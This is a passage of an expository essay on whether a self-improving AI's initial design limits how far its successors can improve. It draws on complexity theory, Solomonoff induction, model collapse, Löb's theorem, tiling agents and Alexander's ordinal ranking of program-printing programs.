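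Hall groups EURISKO with AM as a program that stopped making progress, but Lenat's 1983 paper is more hopeful. He thought EURISKO did best in young fields with many rules of thumb and a way to run experiments, such as the design of three-dimensional computer chips. In 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, it found 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable rules of thumb, but no powerful rules specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that earlier mathematicians had left little to find, or that he had organized the program's knowledge too rigidly. He also warned that a program experimenting inside a simulator of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's. Lenat later started Cyc, a project to give computers general knowledge, which was originally meant to supply that knowledge to EURISKO, according to LessWrong's wiki.

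It is hard to know which explanation is right. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the techniques behind AM's impressive performance were obscure. In a reply drafted before their paper came out, Lenat (1982) agreed that these parts were the heart of the program, and said that much of its power came from writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would explain its successes and failures. Researchers could now do some of these studies, because Lenat's original code turned up in Stanford's archives after he died in 2023, and seveno4's GitHub page, *EURISKO*, provides a version that runs again.

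The story shows that a seed's design can stop a lineage early. It gives less support to the bootstrap fallacy, because the faults were specific and Lenat got further by fixing one of them. He did most of the fixing from outside the program, but a more capable program might have detected that its definitions were getting too long and changed its own language. EURISKO was starting to do this when it added slots.

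Recent AI systems have also weakened the historical evidence for the fallacy. Hall's evidence included the decline of automatic programming, the attempt to make programs write programs. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. But AI became good at programming early, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code. So machines can now do much of the work of building better machines, which neither AM nor EURISKO came close to doing. This doesn't establish Hall's universality, though, because Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and current models still tend to stall when they modify themselves.

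### Inductive bias

A more principled argument for a ceiling starts from the fact that any data fit more than one prediction. After 2, 4, 8, the next number could be 16, if the numbers double, or 14, if the gaps between them grow by two. Any learner that makes a prediction must therefore prefer some patterns to others, and this preference is called its inductive bias.

Ten yes-or-no questions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible answer sheets. After a learner has seen nine of the answers, two sheets remain, and they disagree about the tenth. A learner that treats all sheets as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the last question. If a learner instead considers only eight of the sheets, three well-chosen answers may be enough to pick out the right one. But if the right sheet is among the other 1,016, no amount of data will lead the learner to it.

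Hall presents critics' conclusion that any usable learner has limited generality, because fast learning needs a strong bias and a strong bias restricts what a system can learn. If they are right, the designers' choice of bias would determine which successors a self-improving system can discover.

The argument works against a learner whose bias permanently rules out some patterns. But a bias can also be a matter of degree, so that the learner tries likely patterns before unlikely ones. Hall adds that people build up part of their bias through experience, and that different people have different biases. One scientist may be stuck with a bad bias for life while another happens to have one that fits. A self-improving system might likewise revise its bias when it stops making progress. The rule for revising it would have its own bias, but if that bias is only a weak preference, it may just slow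 the system down.

### Solomonoff's ideal learner

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction describes a learner whose bias excludes no pattern a computer could produce. In a simple version, the learner gives every possible program a starting weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. (These weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.) To predict the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, the learner drops every program that has already got a digit wrong and picks the digit with the most total weight among the remaining programs.

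This learner makes surprisingly few mistakes. Whenever it is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong too, and it drops them. After $k$ mistakes, the remaining weight is at most $2^{-k}$. If a program of $L$ bits is really producing the data, its weight of $2^{-L}$ always remains. Therefore

$$2^{-L} \le 2^{-k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \le L.$$

A 100-bit program can fool the learner at most 100 times, even if the string goes on forever.

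No computer can carry out this method exactly, because some programs run forever without producing another digit, and no procedure can identify all of them. A computer can approximate the method by running programs up to a certain length for a limited time, then raising both limits. Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations, and infers that no theorem could prove that learning must stop at a fixed level.

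He seems to be right that there is no fixed level, but for every learner that a computer can actually run, another program can work out its next prediction and output the opposite digit, making it wrong every time. Giving the learner more time fixes that failure, but a slower program can then defeat it in the same way. If a seed's program determines how each successor responds to the data, the whole lineage is also one program, so the seed's design guarantees that there is a string the lineage will always predict wrongly. It doesn't follow that the number of improvements is finite, because the lineage could keep getting better at other things forever.

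Solomonoff's method also involves no recursive self-improvement, so its depth is zero. One short program can approximate the ideal more and more closely just by using higher limits, without changing how it searches. The method is far too slow to use, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates. A practical learner needs shortcuts, and Solomonoff's result doesn't show whether a system can keep finding them.

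### Chimpanzees, people and science

Evolution has a similar search problem, because more complicated organisms can vary in more ways. Hall thinks it should therefore have stalled at single-celled life, much as AM did with arithmetic. Since it didn't, he suspects that life has some way of keeping the search manageable as complexity grows, and that software could use it too.

He also compares people with chimpanzees, which have nearly the same genes as us and shared an ancestor with us about five million years ago. Yet when he wrote, there were only about 100,000 chimpanzees, while people had spread over the whole planet. Neanderthals had larger brains than ours, but Hall says their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He concludes that our ancestors crossed a mental threshold and that "a general, unlimited learning ability" would explain the result.

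Human history is better evidence that a learner can be general than that it can improve without limit. A small difference in brains evidently made an enormous difference to what humans could do, which suggests that a system's initial design matters a great deal. But humans may just have become good enough at teaching and copying for each generation to keep the last one's inventions. That would produce the same history even if there were a limit to improvement far above our current abilities.

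Hall finds the scientific community the most compelling example. A single person has a limited memory and eventually dies, but science as a whole has no obvious upper bound. Scientists also keep getting past the intuitions they were born with. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, but mathematicians can work out its properties, and this gets easier with practice. Hall reasons that if we can build one machine with human-level intelligence, we can build a community of them that could improve without limit, and he declares the universality hypothesis true.

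That claim is too strong. Modern science has lasted only a few centuries, and we would see steady growth over that time whether science had no limit or only a distant one. Hall is right to object when critics generalize from a few decades of failed programs, but he is also generalizing from a limited record.

Science also differs greatly from one program rewriting itself in isolation. Experiments keep giving scientists outside evidence that can show a widely accepted theory is wrong, and new people join who haven't spent their lives defending it. Hall himself doubts that a single mind would do as well, since even one with unlimited time and memory might become too set in its ways to keep learning. He also suggests that the average person may fall slightly below universality, and that unlimited feedback would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. On this evidence, a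 population of learners with access to the world is much more likely to keep improving without limit than an isolated machine.

### Hanson's plateau

The economist Robin Hanson draws nearly the opposite lesson from people and their institutions. As bhauth summarizes his argument in *ai self improvement is possible*, neither has become vastly intelligent by improving itself, so using intelligence to increase intelligence must have diminishing returns. Self-improving systems should then plateau at similar levels of intelligence.

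Individuals don't provide very strong evidence of a limit, because people have never been able to edit their brains. A student can study, take notes and practise, but she can't give herself a better memory and then use it to design an even better one. Institutions provide stronger evidence, because a company can replace its rules, its equipment and eventually every employee, yet none has pulled endlessly ahead of the rest. But companies still have to hire human beings, so they can't replace their staff with a more intelligent kind of worker. Science may also be a counterexample, since today's researchers use earlier discoveries to answer far more questions than researchers could in 1600. Whether that counts as an institution becoming vastly more intelligent is partly a matter of definition.

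bhauth replies that returns don't seem to diminish around the human level. Early mammals changed more in their genes and anatomy on the way to early apes than early apes did on the way to humans, but the second step brought a much larger increase in intelligence. A few more changes separate an average person from the most intelligent people.

This is a good reason to doubt that the human brain is near the top of what is possible, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson. Evolution made those changes without understanding them, so they show how much ability a change in brain design can bring, but not how hard it is for a mind to find the next change. Hanson's argument depends on both. Each improvement could be extremely valuable and still take more work to discover than the one before.

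Even if Hanson is right about a plateau, it wouldn't show that the initial design fixes the depth of self-improvement. He expects self-improving systems to end up at similar levels, which would make the initial design less important. Diminishing returns also don't have to end a lineage, because it can go through more rounds of improvement (depth) even if each adds little capability (height).

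## Whether a program can gain information by rewriting itself

Hanson's plateau depends on how hard it is to find the next improvement. Another argument for a limit concerns information and applies even to a lineage with unlimited time to search. The argument is that a program that rewrites itself without outside help only rearranges what its designers gave it, so its successors can't know more than it did. It is a theorem that the seed of a closed lineage almost completely fixes how much information its successors can contain, but this limit is weaker than it sounds.

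### The shortest description of a successor

The algorithmic complexity of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits because no program can do much better than store the whole record. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that is the same for every object (Legg, 2006, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*), because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

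Now take a closed, deterministic lineage. Nothing enters it from outside after the start, not even random numbers, and each program outputs the next. Call the seed $P_0$ and its $n$th successor $P_n$. Anyone who wants to recreate $P_n$ can store the seed, the number $n$, and a short loop that runs the seed, then runs the program it outputs, and so on for $n$ rounds. So

$$K(P_n) \le K(P_0) + K(n) + c,$$

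where $K$ stands for complexity and $c$ is roughly the length of the loop.

Writing $n$ in binary takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. For a million generations that is about 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text usually take. The recipe must also show where the number ends and the seed begins. A self-delimiting code does this by marking its own end, and Legg gives its length as at most $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n + 1$ bits. For a million, this comes to $19.9 + 8.6 + 1$, or nearly 30 bits. The constant $c$ is added only once.

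Taken alone, each round could add a constant number of bits, but a million rounds can't add a million times as many, because one copy of the loop describes all of them. Complexity can even fall between rounds. Generation $10^{100}$ comes long after generation one million, but the number $10^{100}$ has a very short description, so that successor can be only slightly more complex than the seed.

### Mahoney's self-improving programs

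In June 2008 the data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney asked an internet mailing list whether anyone had a model of agents that improve themselves without help. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, ruled out genetic algorithms, where an external test picks the winners, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve. Among his arguments against self-improvement was that no machine can output another of greater algorithmic complexity. (Strictly, the output can be more complex by a constant.)

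That September he produced his own model, which Yampolskiy describes. A goal is a function $G$ that gives every number a score. A program $P$ receives a time limit $t$, and $P(t)$ is the number it outputs within $t$ steps, or 0 if it hasn't finished. The program has the goal $G$ if, beyond some point, a longer time limit never lowers its score and the score has no maximum. Another program $Q$ improves on $P$ if both have the goal and $Q$ scores higher at some time limit. The definition is evidently also meant to require that $P$ doesn't overtake $Q$ later. Given the input $-1$, each program outputs its successor. The first program, or seed, counts as recursively self-improving if this produces an infinite sequence in which every program improves on the one before.

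Mahoney proved that the complexity of the $n$th program is $O(\log n)$, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed multiple of $\log n$. Yampolskiy concludes that, in practice, a program would gain very little knowledge by rewriting itself.

This doesn't limit the number of rounds, because the definition requires an infinite sequence. For example, let the score of a number be the number itself, and let program $i$ output $t+i$ whenever it has time to print an answer. On input $-1$, it prints its own text with $i$ raised by one. Every program outscores its predecessor, although only the counter $i$ grows. Twenty bits are enough to number more than a million programs.

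This lineage never ends, but its depth is zero because no program in it is better than its predecessor at producing a successor. Mahoney's definition requires progress toward the goal, but it doesn't require the rewriting to improve.

Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, raised the related objection that "rewriting itself" is an illusion, because there is no real difference between a program and its data. Mahoney agreed that his definitions couldn't distinguish self-improvement from an ordinary program whose output gets better the longer it runs. He suggested adding that self-improvement must use no information that was unavailable at the start. By this rule he counted computer-aided design of faster computers and genetic engineering for larger brains as self-improvement, but excluded education, evolution and machine learning. The examples he counted don't fit the rule very well, because chip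 designers measure real chips and genetic engineers would have to find out how the larger brains worked.

### Better programs can be simpler

The bound would limit depth if a better program always had to be more complex. A Twitter user called Anton made an argument of this kind, defining intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions from available information. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a LessWrong post, replies that better predictors can be simpler. A bad predictor may make mistakes in an elaborate pattern that takes information to specify.

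One commenter on the post imagines a program that stores a hundred measured points from the path of a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. A second program stores only the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates the curve. The second program contains less information but makes better predictions.

Anton's argument is stronger if the seed is already the shortest program with its level of ability, because any better program must then be at least as complex. But commenters doubted that a seed written by people would be anywhere near that short. Real software contains a lot of material that a successor could drop.

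Algorithmic complexity also ignores running time. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. Another commenter points out that AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after $10^{20}$ games have nearly the same complexity, because a few characters in the source code specify the number of games, assuming any random numbers come from a short formula. Yet the version with more practice plays far better under ordinary time limits.

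Mathematics is a larger example of the same thing. Its axioms fit into a short text, but as the commenter also points out, an AI that knows them doesn't instantly prove every theorem that follows from them.

In principle, a short program with no mathematical training could find a proof of any provable theorem. It would go through all possible texts, shortest first, checking each with a program that verifies every step of a proof. The first valid proof it found would have low complexity however long it was, since the axioms, the checker, the statement of the theorem and a loop are enough to specify it. But the search would usually take impractically long, so a system could gain a great deal just by drawing conclusions faster from rules it already has.

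Some facts can't be deduced from the information a system already has. If someone flips a coin and hides it, no successor the system builds can work out which side is up, however intelligent. The same commenter accepts this as the true core of Anton's argument, but adds that an AI could also improve by learning from data it hasn't seen yet, such as the videos on YouTube.

If a program takes in data, the bound on its successor's complexity rises by the complexity of those data. Mahoney estimated that human genes supply about $10^7$ bits of information for building a brain that can learn $10^9$ bits, a hundred times as much. But new information doesn't necessarily make a program more capable. Recording coin flips, for example, would only increase its complexity.

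### What a simple predictor can't learn

Legg found a more direct connection between complexity and ability. He says that a predictor can learn a sequence of zeros and ones if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every predictor that a computer can run fails on some sequence, such as the one that always continues with the opposite of its prediction. Legg's theorem says that if a predictor $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $m$ bits, then

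$$K(p) > m - c,$$

where $c$ is again a constant.

The proof is short. A program that generates the contrary sequence needs only a copy of $p$ and an instruction to reverse its predictions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than $p$. But $p$ can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $m$ bits, and it can't learn this one, so the contrary sequence must have a complexity of more than $m$ bits. The complexity of $p$ must therefore be nearly $m$ bits or more. The result holds even though Legg's predictors have unlimited time and can read any amount of the sequence. It also holds for measures of complexity that take computing time into account.

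A predictor only slightly more complex than $m$ bits can learn to predict any sequence generated by a program of up to $m$ bits. If its designers tell it how many of these programs go on producing digits forever, it can run all programs up to that length side by side until that many have produced enough digits, then copy the next digit from one that matches the observations so far. This number takes about $m$ bits to specify, and no single algorithm can compute it for every $m$. Watching the sequence doesn't reveal it either, so the predictor has to get it from its designers or some other source.

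For a simple seed in a closed lineage, this is a real limit. Suppose we want a successor that can learn every sequence up to 100 bits more complex than the seed. Leaving constants aside, the $\log n$ bound means this would take at least $2^{86}$ generations. At a billion successors per second, that is over two billion years.

But a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. Legg's example, which always predicts 0, can learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if the digits before them have a complexity of a billion bits. Better predictors can learn subtler patterns that are more complex than themselves. So a simple seed can't produce a successor that learns everything, but it might produce one that learns nearly everything it meets. An opponent with a copy of the system could confront it with the contrary sequence, but there is no obvious reason to expect that sequence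 in physics or biology.

In an earlier message, *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney cited Legg's paper and asked whether a simpler seed could use brute-force computation to make up for having less knowledge. It could for many tasks but, by Legg's theorem, not for all. Mahoney guessed that the smallest workable seed might need as much information as its hardware or programming language, plus some model of its environment.

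### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy argues that a program can't deliberately make itself more capable. Suppose program $R$ can't solve a certain problem, but it rewrites itself and the new version can. Yampolskiy says the rewriting could count as part of the solution. $R$ could then solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. Mahoney had earlier made the same point, saying that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart".

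The argument depends on what "can't solve" means. If it means that $R$ would never solve the problem, even with unlimited time and memory and the help of everything it might build, then the contradiction is real. But this definition doesn't count gains in speed as improvement, so a thousand generations of ever faster systems would have exactly the ability of the seed.

In practice, people usually want to know what a system can do in limited time. Suppose a seed takes 1,000 hours to solve each problem of some kind, and it spends a year, or 8,760 hours, building a successor that takes one hour. For a single problem, the seed would have finished much sooner by solving it directly. By the ninth problem, the seed and its successor together have spent 8,769 hours, while the seed alone would have needed 9,000. The seed can build something that solves a problem in an hour, even though it can't do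 so itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post likewise says that when one AI builds another that does something, the first AI did it too in a sense, but it would be odd to ignore the second.

The argument also requires the seed to have access to anything its successor uses. A successor with a larger memory might solve a problem that wouldn't fit in the seed's memory. A successor that has run an experiment might have a result that the seed couldn't have calculated.

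Yampolskiy also suggests that making more intelligence could be impossible for the same reason that perpetual motion is. The comparison fits information better than intelligence, because a closed lineage can gain hardly any information about the outside world but can still replace a slow method with a fast one.

### Language models trained on their own output

Training a language model on text from an earlier model is another way for a lineage to work without outside information. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, gives a mathematical model of the process. Let $P$ be the distribution of real data, meaning how often each possible text occurs in them. Let $Q_t$ be the distribution that model $t$ produces, and let $\alpha_t$ be the share of outside data in round $t$. The next model learns from the mixture

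$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)Q_t.$$

Training makes the new model match this mixture as closely as possible. It has no step that favours better text over worse.

Under Zenil's original theorem, the models must degenerate if $\alpha_t$ shrinks toward zero. They lose variety, because a phrase missing from one round's sample may never return. They also drift from the real data as small random errors build up uncorrected. Zenil extends the theorem to groups of models that learn from each other, since a group can also be closed to outside data.

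The loss of variety can be calculated for a simple case with no outside data, where variety is the chance that two randomly chosen items differ. If each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in a sample of $N$ items from the last one, each round multiplies the expected variety by $1-1/N$. With 1,000 items per round, about 37% remains after 1,000 rounds. But if the sample starts at 1,000 and doubles every round, more than 99% remains forever. Experiments on real models have also found this kind of collapse, but the theorem depends on the sampling as well as on the lack of outside data.

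A later version of the paper corrects the claim about the outside share. If we ignore sampling errors, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the real data by $1-\alpha_t$. Suppose the outside share is $1/2$, then $1/3$, then $1/4$, and so on. The remaining gap is

$$\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac34 \times \cdots,$$

which approaches zero even though the outside share does too. If the shares are $1/4$, $1/9$, $1/16$ and so on, half the gap remains forever. What matters in this calculation is whether the shares add up to an unlimited total. Random errors make the task harder, so a lineage with a vanishing outside share may also need growing samples.

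The original version also assumed that as a system became more autonomous, the share of outside data it used would shrink toward zero. The revised version rejects this, because a highly autonomous system could run its own experiments. It might also get better at choosing which experiments to run, and so learn more from each one.

Even after the corrections, a model that perfectly imitates itself, with unlimited samples and no outside data, stays exactly the same, so it neither collapses nor improves. A seed whose only method is to imitate its own output therefore has a depth of zero because of its design, and more computing power won't change that.

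### Symbolic models and outside tests

Zenil's proposed escape is for the system to look for short programs that could have produced its data. After seeing 2, 4, 6, 8, it might find a program that prints the even numbers, which also predicts 10 and 12. The original paper said that a preference for short programs lets a system escape the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about their source. The revised version drops this claim. More computing power can reveal a pattern already in the data, but the system still has to test whether the pattern continues.

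Zenil tested this with 48 hidden rules that generate zeros and ones. Each system started with eight digits and gained one more in each of 14 rounds. In the closed version, the system added its own prediction to the evidence. In the second version, it received the true digit at a random position, and in the third, it received the true digit at a position where the leading candidate rules predicted different digits.

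| Source of new digits | Accuracy on later digits | Hidden rules found |
|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| True digits, random positions | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| True digits, chosen positions | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three systems agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so that agreement couldn't show which ones were improving. Two of them succeeded, but the experimenters had supplied a list of 11,250 candidate rules that included the right answers, so their success doesn't show that such a system could discover an arbitrary rule.

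Outside tests also matter in current AI research. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with more reliable evaluators.

A test can be independent of a model's opinions without bringing in any new information. Zenil counts the rules of a game as an external signal, because the model can't change who won by being confident. For the $\log n$ bound, however, rules that the designers included are part of the seed. A lineage with a built-in proof checker could therefore receive no new information and still get a correct verdict on every proof it tries. It would never run out of theorems, but its verdicts could become unreliable if a successor altered the checker.

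## Whether a system can prove its successors trustworthy

A system that plans to rewrite its own proof checker, or build a machine with a different one, has reason to seek proof that the successor will reason correctly. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares want a system's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is. Otherwise, a small fault in how one generation judges proposed changes could affect every later generation.

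Theorems in logic limit what a system can prove about its successors. For one kind of system, these limits mean that the initial design fixes the depth of recursive self-improvement, as bhauth suspected.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which can be mediocre, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

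The searcher generates pieces of rewriting code, each paired with a possible proof that running the code now would lead to higher utility than carrying on as before. When it finds a valid proof, the machine runs that code, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching for other rewrites. So a proof that it should switch now is also a proof that it shouldn't wait for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, given its utility function and assuming its axioms are consistent.

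Even with unlimited computing power, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks people couldn't do much with such an improvement either. He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, since engineers often adopt a change because it worked when they tried it.

The machine faces a further difficulty when it changes its own searcher. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worthwhile. But finding rewrites sooner is useful only if the rewrites are good, and the reason to expect good rewrites is that the machine will have proved each one good first. To rely on that reason, the machine seems to need the general principle that whatever it proves is true.

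### Löb's theorem

Let $S$ be a consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that includes ordinary arithmetic. We would like $S$ to prove, for every statement $A$, that if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$ is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that $S$ can prove this only for statements it can already prove. So $S$ can confirm the conclusion of a particular proof it is given, but it can't prove in general that the conclusions of its proofs are true.

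The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose $S$ proves "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$". Let $L$ be the sentence "if $S$ proves $L$, then $A$". Arithmetic can express such a sentence, much as a program can obtain its own source code.

1. If $S$ proves $L$, then $S$ also proves that it proves $L$, because arithmetic is enough to check a proof line by line. Putting this together with $L$ gives $A$. So $S$ can establish that if it proves $L$, it proves $A$.
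2. By our supposition, if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$ is true. So $S$ can establish that if it proves $L$, then $A$ is true.
3. That is the sentence $L$, so $S$ has now proved $L$.
4. It can therefore prove that it has proved $L$, and $A$ follows.

If $A$ is the statement $0=1$, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. No consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove that $0=1$.

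### A countdown in the axioms

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to what they called tiling agents. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes these as agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. Suppose a parent agent acts only when it has proved in a formal system $S$ that the action will achieve its goal, and it is considering building a child that also uses $S$ and follows the same rule.

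1. The parent reads the child's code and proves that the child will act only after proving in $S$ that the action achieves the goal.
2. The parent can't work out in advance which action the child will choose. If it could, it would hardly need the child.
3. To approve the child, the parent therefore has to show that for any action the child might take, if $S$ proves that the action achieves the goal, then the action really does achieve it.
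4. By Löb's theorem, $S$ can show this only for actions that it can already prove will achieve the goal. The parent can't give the general assurance, so it doesn't build the child.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. The child may have no flaw and could even be an exact copy of the parent. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the obstacle as a failure to justify even obviously safe rewrites.

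An assistant that only proves theorems causes less trouble. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that may perform some action once it has established a statement $A$. Its assistant, which also uses $S$, reports a proof of $A$. The machine has then established that $S$ proves $A$, but it can't conclude $A$ without checking the whole proof, even though it has already established that the check will succeed. The programmer can fix this by letting the machine act on "$S$ proves $A$" as well as on $A$.

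Weaver shows that this fix is incomplete. For example, the machine might be able to prove "either $A$ is true or $S$ proves $A$" but neither half on its own, in which case it still has no permission to act. A child that acts independently poses an even harder problem, because the parent must approve all the child's future judgements at once.

The parent can approve a child that uses a weaker system than its own. Let $S_0$ be the weakest system that the designers would accept. Let $S_1$ be $S_0$ with extra axioms stating that whatever $S_0$ proves is true. $S_2$ adds the same assurance about $S_1$, and so on. A parent that uses $S_n$ can then approve a child that uses $S_{n-1}$, which can approve a child of its own:

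$$S_n \rightarrow S_{n-1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow S_1 \rightarrow S_0.$$

After $n$ handovers the lineage reaches $S_0$ and stops. The number of layers of trust in the seed is the number of handovers.

This is the clearest literal case of an initial design fixing the depth of self-improvement. Faster chips and more time wouldn't help the last machine, because it lacks an axiom. The depth is at most $n$, and lower if some of the children aren't better improvers than their parents. Each successor can also prove less mathematics than its parent, since $S_n$ can prove that $S_{n-1}$ is consistent, which $S_{n-1}$ can't prove itself. The designers could restart the countdown by giving the last machine new axioms, but the lineage would then depend on the designers.

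However, the designers can choose a large $n$. Anyone who believes that $S_0$ proves only truths has equally good reason to believe it of $S_1$ and $S_2$. Since $10^{100}$ has a short description, a seed with that many layers of trust needn't be much longer than a seed with ten. At a billion handovers per second, its lineage would take about $3 \times 10^{83}$ years to use them up, so the limit, though real, needn't stop self-improvement in practice.

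### Ranking programs that print programs

The countdown doesn't depend on this particular way of adding axioms. Alexander proved a more general theorem in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) and explained it less formally in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020).

Alexander uses a set of programs defined in terms of itself as a simple mathematical stand-in for an AI's ability to program other AIs. A program belongs to the set exactly when everything it prints belongs to the set, and he takes the smallest set for which this is true, which excludes a program that prints its own text. He doesn't use the simpler definition "a program that prints programs" because the printed programs might not print anything themselves, and "a program that prints programs that print programs" has the same problem one level down.

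Every program in the set has a rank, which is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all its outputs. Ordinals are numbers that continue the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is $\omega$ (omega), followed by $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and eventually $\omega \cdot 2$.

| Program | What it prints | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Nothing | 0 |
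| Print the rank 0 program | One program of rank 0 | 1 |
| Print the rank 1 program | One program of rank 1 | 2 |
| Start with the rank 0 program and keep adding another "print" instruction, printing each result | Programs of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on forever | $\omega$ |
| Print the rank $\omega$ program | One program of rank $\omega$ | $\omega+1$ |

For finite ranks, this works much like generation rank, which counts the generations a machine can still produce. Alexander thinks getting further up the scale takes creativity. Anyone can go from $\omega$ to $\omega+1$ and $\omega+2$ by adding "print" instructions, but to reach $\omega \cdot 2$ they have to notice the pattern and write a loop that adds them all.

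Alexander then measures an AI by the programs it knows to be in the set. The AI's level is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all those programs. In the idealized sense used here, an AI knows a fact if it would eventually list that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows, including all the logical consequences. Alexander calls this level a kind of intelligence, though he accepts that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name.

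### Why a parent outranks its child

An AI is truthful, in Alexander's terms, if everything it knows is true. Suppose a truthful parent $X$ creates a truthful child $Y$, and $X$ knows both $Y$'s code and that $Y$ is truthful. Then $X$ must have a higher level than $Y$.

1. $X$ writes a program $P$ that would run $Y$, tell it to name members of the set forever, and print its answers. To write $P$, $X$ only has to paste in $Y$'s code. It never has to run it.
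2. Since $X$ knows that $Y$ is truthful, it knows that everything $P$ prints belongs to the set.
3. By the definition of the set, $P$ belongs to it too, and $X$ knows this.
4. The rank of $P$ is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the programs $Y$ would name. This is exactly $Y$'s level.
5. $X$'s level is greater than the rank of every program it knows to be in the set, and $P$ is one of them. So $X$'s level is greater than $Y$'s.

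A sequence of ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, however high it starts. So a lineage must end if every parent works alone, knows its child's code, and knows that the child is truthful. Alexander points out that this conclusion should interest even people who don't think his measure has anything to do with intelligence. The theorem also covers a parent that rewrites itself and a parent that picks its child at random from a known list.

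A truthful AI of this idealized kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness, a result that Alexander takes from the logician William Reinhardt. A system that copies itself is therefore not a counterexample, even though the copy has the same level as the original. The system can print the copy, but it can't know that the copy is truthful.

### A finite lineage of no fixed length

bhauth's dilemma offered either a fixed depth or unlimited potential. Alexander's theorem allows something in between. Take a seed with level $\omega$. Its child must have a lower level, and every ordinal below $\omega$ is a whole number. The child's level could be ten, a million or $10^{100}$, and after that the lineage can have at most that many further handovers. The seed's design guarantees that the lineage will end, but no number in the design limits how long it can last. The seed might even wait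 to find out how much energy was available before choosing.

A higher seed lets a lineage postpone the choice or make it more than once. From $\omega+5$, the lineage can make five handovers before it reaches $\omega$ and has to pick a whole number. From $\omega \cdot 2$, it can drop to $\omega+n$ for any whole number $n$, count down to $\omega$, and then pick another whole number.

Any mathematically competent seed would start above $\omega$. Anyone who follows the table above knows that the program of rank $\omega+1$ belongs to the set, so their level is already higher than $\omega+1$. The theorem sets no maximum number of rounds for such a seed. The lineage that started from $S_n$ had exactly $n$ handovers only because the designers chose a particular chain of systems with $S_0$ at the bottom.

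The theorem also limits only what an AI could eventually prove given unlimited time, not its speed or practical skill. Alexander accepts that a child might be too fast for its parent to feasibly simulate, and might also be better at solving problems. The child could know more than its parent by any real deadline, because the parent would take so long to reach the same conclusions. An AI that designs chips or trains other models might never need the mathematics that its ancestors gave up.

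Alexander compares this to a game by the mathematicians Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris, in which a player cuts heads off a hydra. The hydra seems to grow as the player cuts, but it always dies if the player keeps going. A lineage could seem to get stronger with each generation while its level kept falling.

### When the theorem doesn't apply

In his 2019 paper, Alexander argues that these results count against an intelligence explosion, because a machine's designer would presumably know its code and want it to believe only true mathematics. But wanting a successor to be truthful is different from knowing that it is. Developers have the weights of the language models they train but no proof that a model is truthful, and current models plainly make mistakes. Human parents don't know their children's code or whether everything their children come to believe will be true. The theorem doesn't stop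 such lineages from continuing.

A child can also learn after its parent has built it. Alexander replies that we could tell the parent everything the child had observed, and the parent would be ahead again. But if the parent is no longer around to be told, the child may rise above the level at which the parent stopped, and the next generation can start from there. The child could do this by trusting someone else. In one of Alexander's own examples, an agent might accept that a certain large ordinal is genuine because a mathematics professor it trusts said so. People learn much of their mathematics this way, without proving that their teachers are sound.

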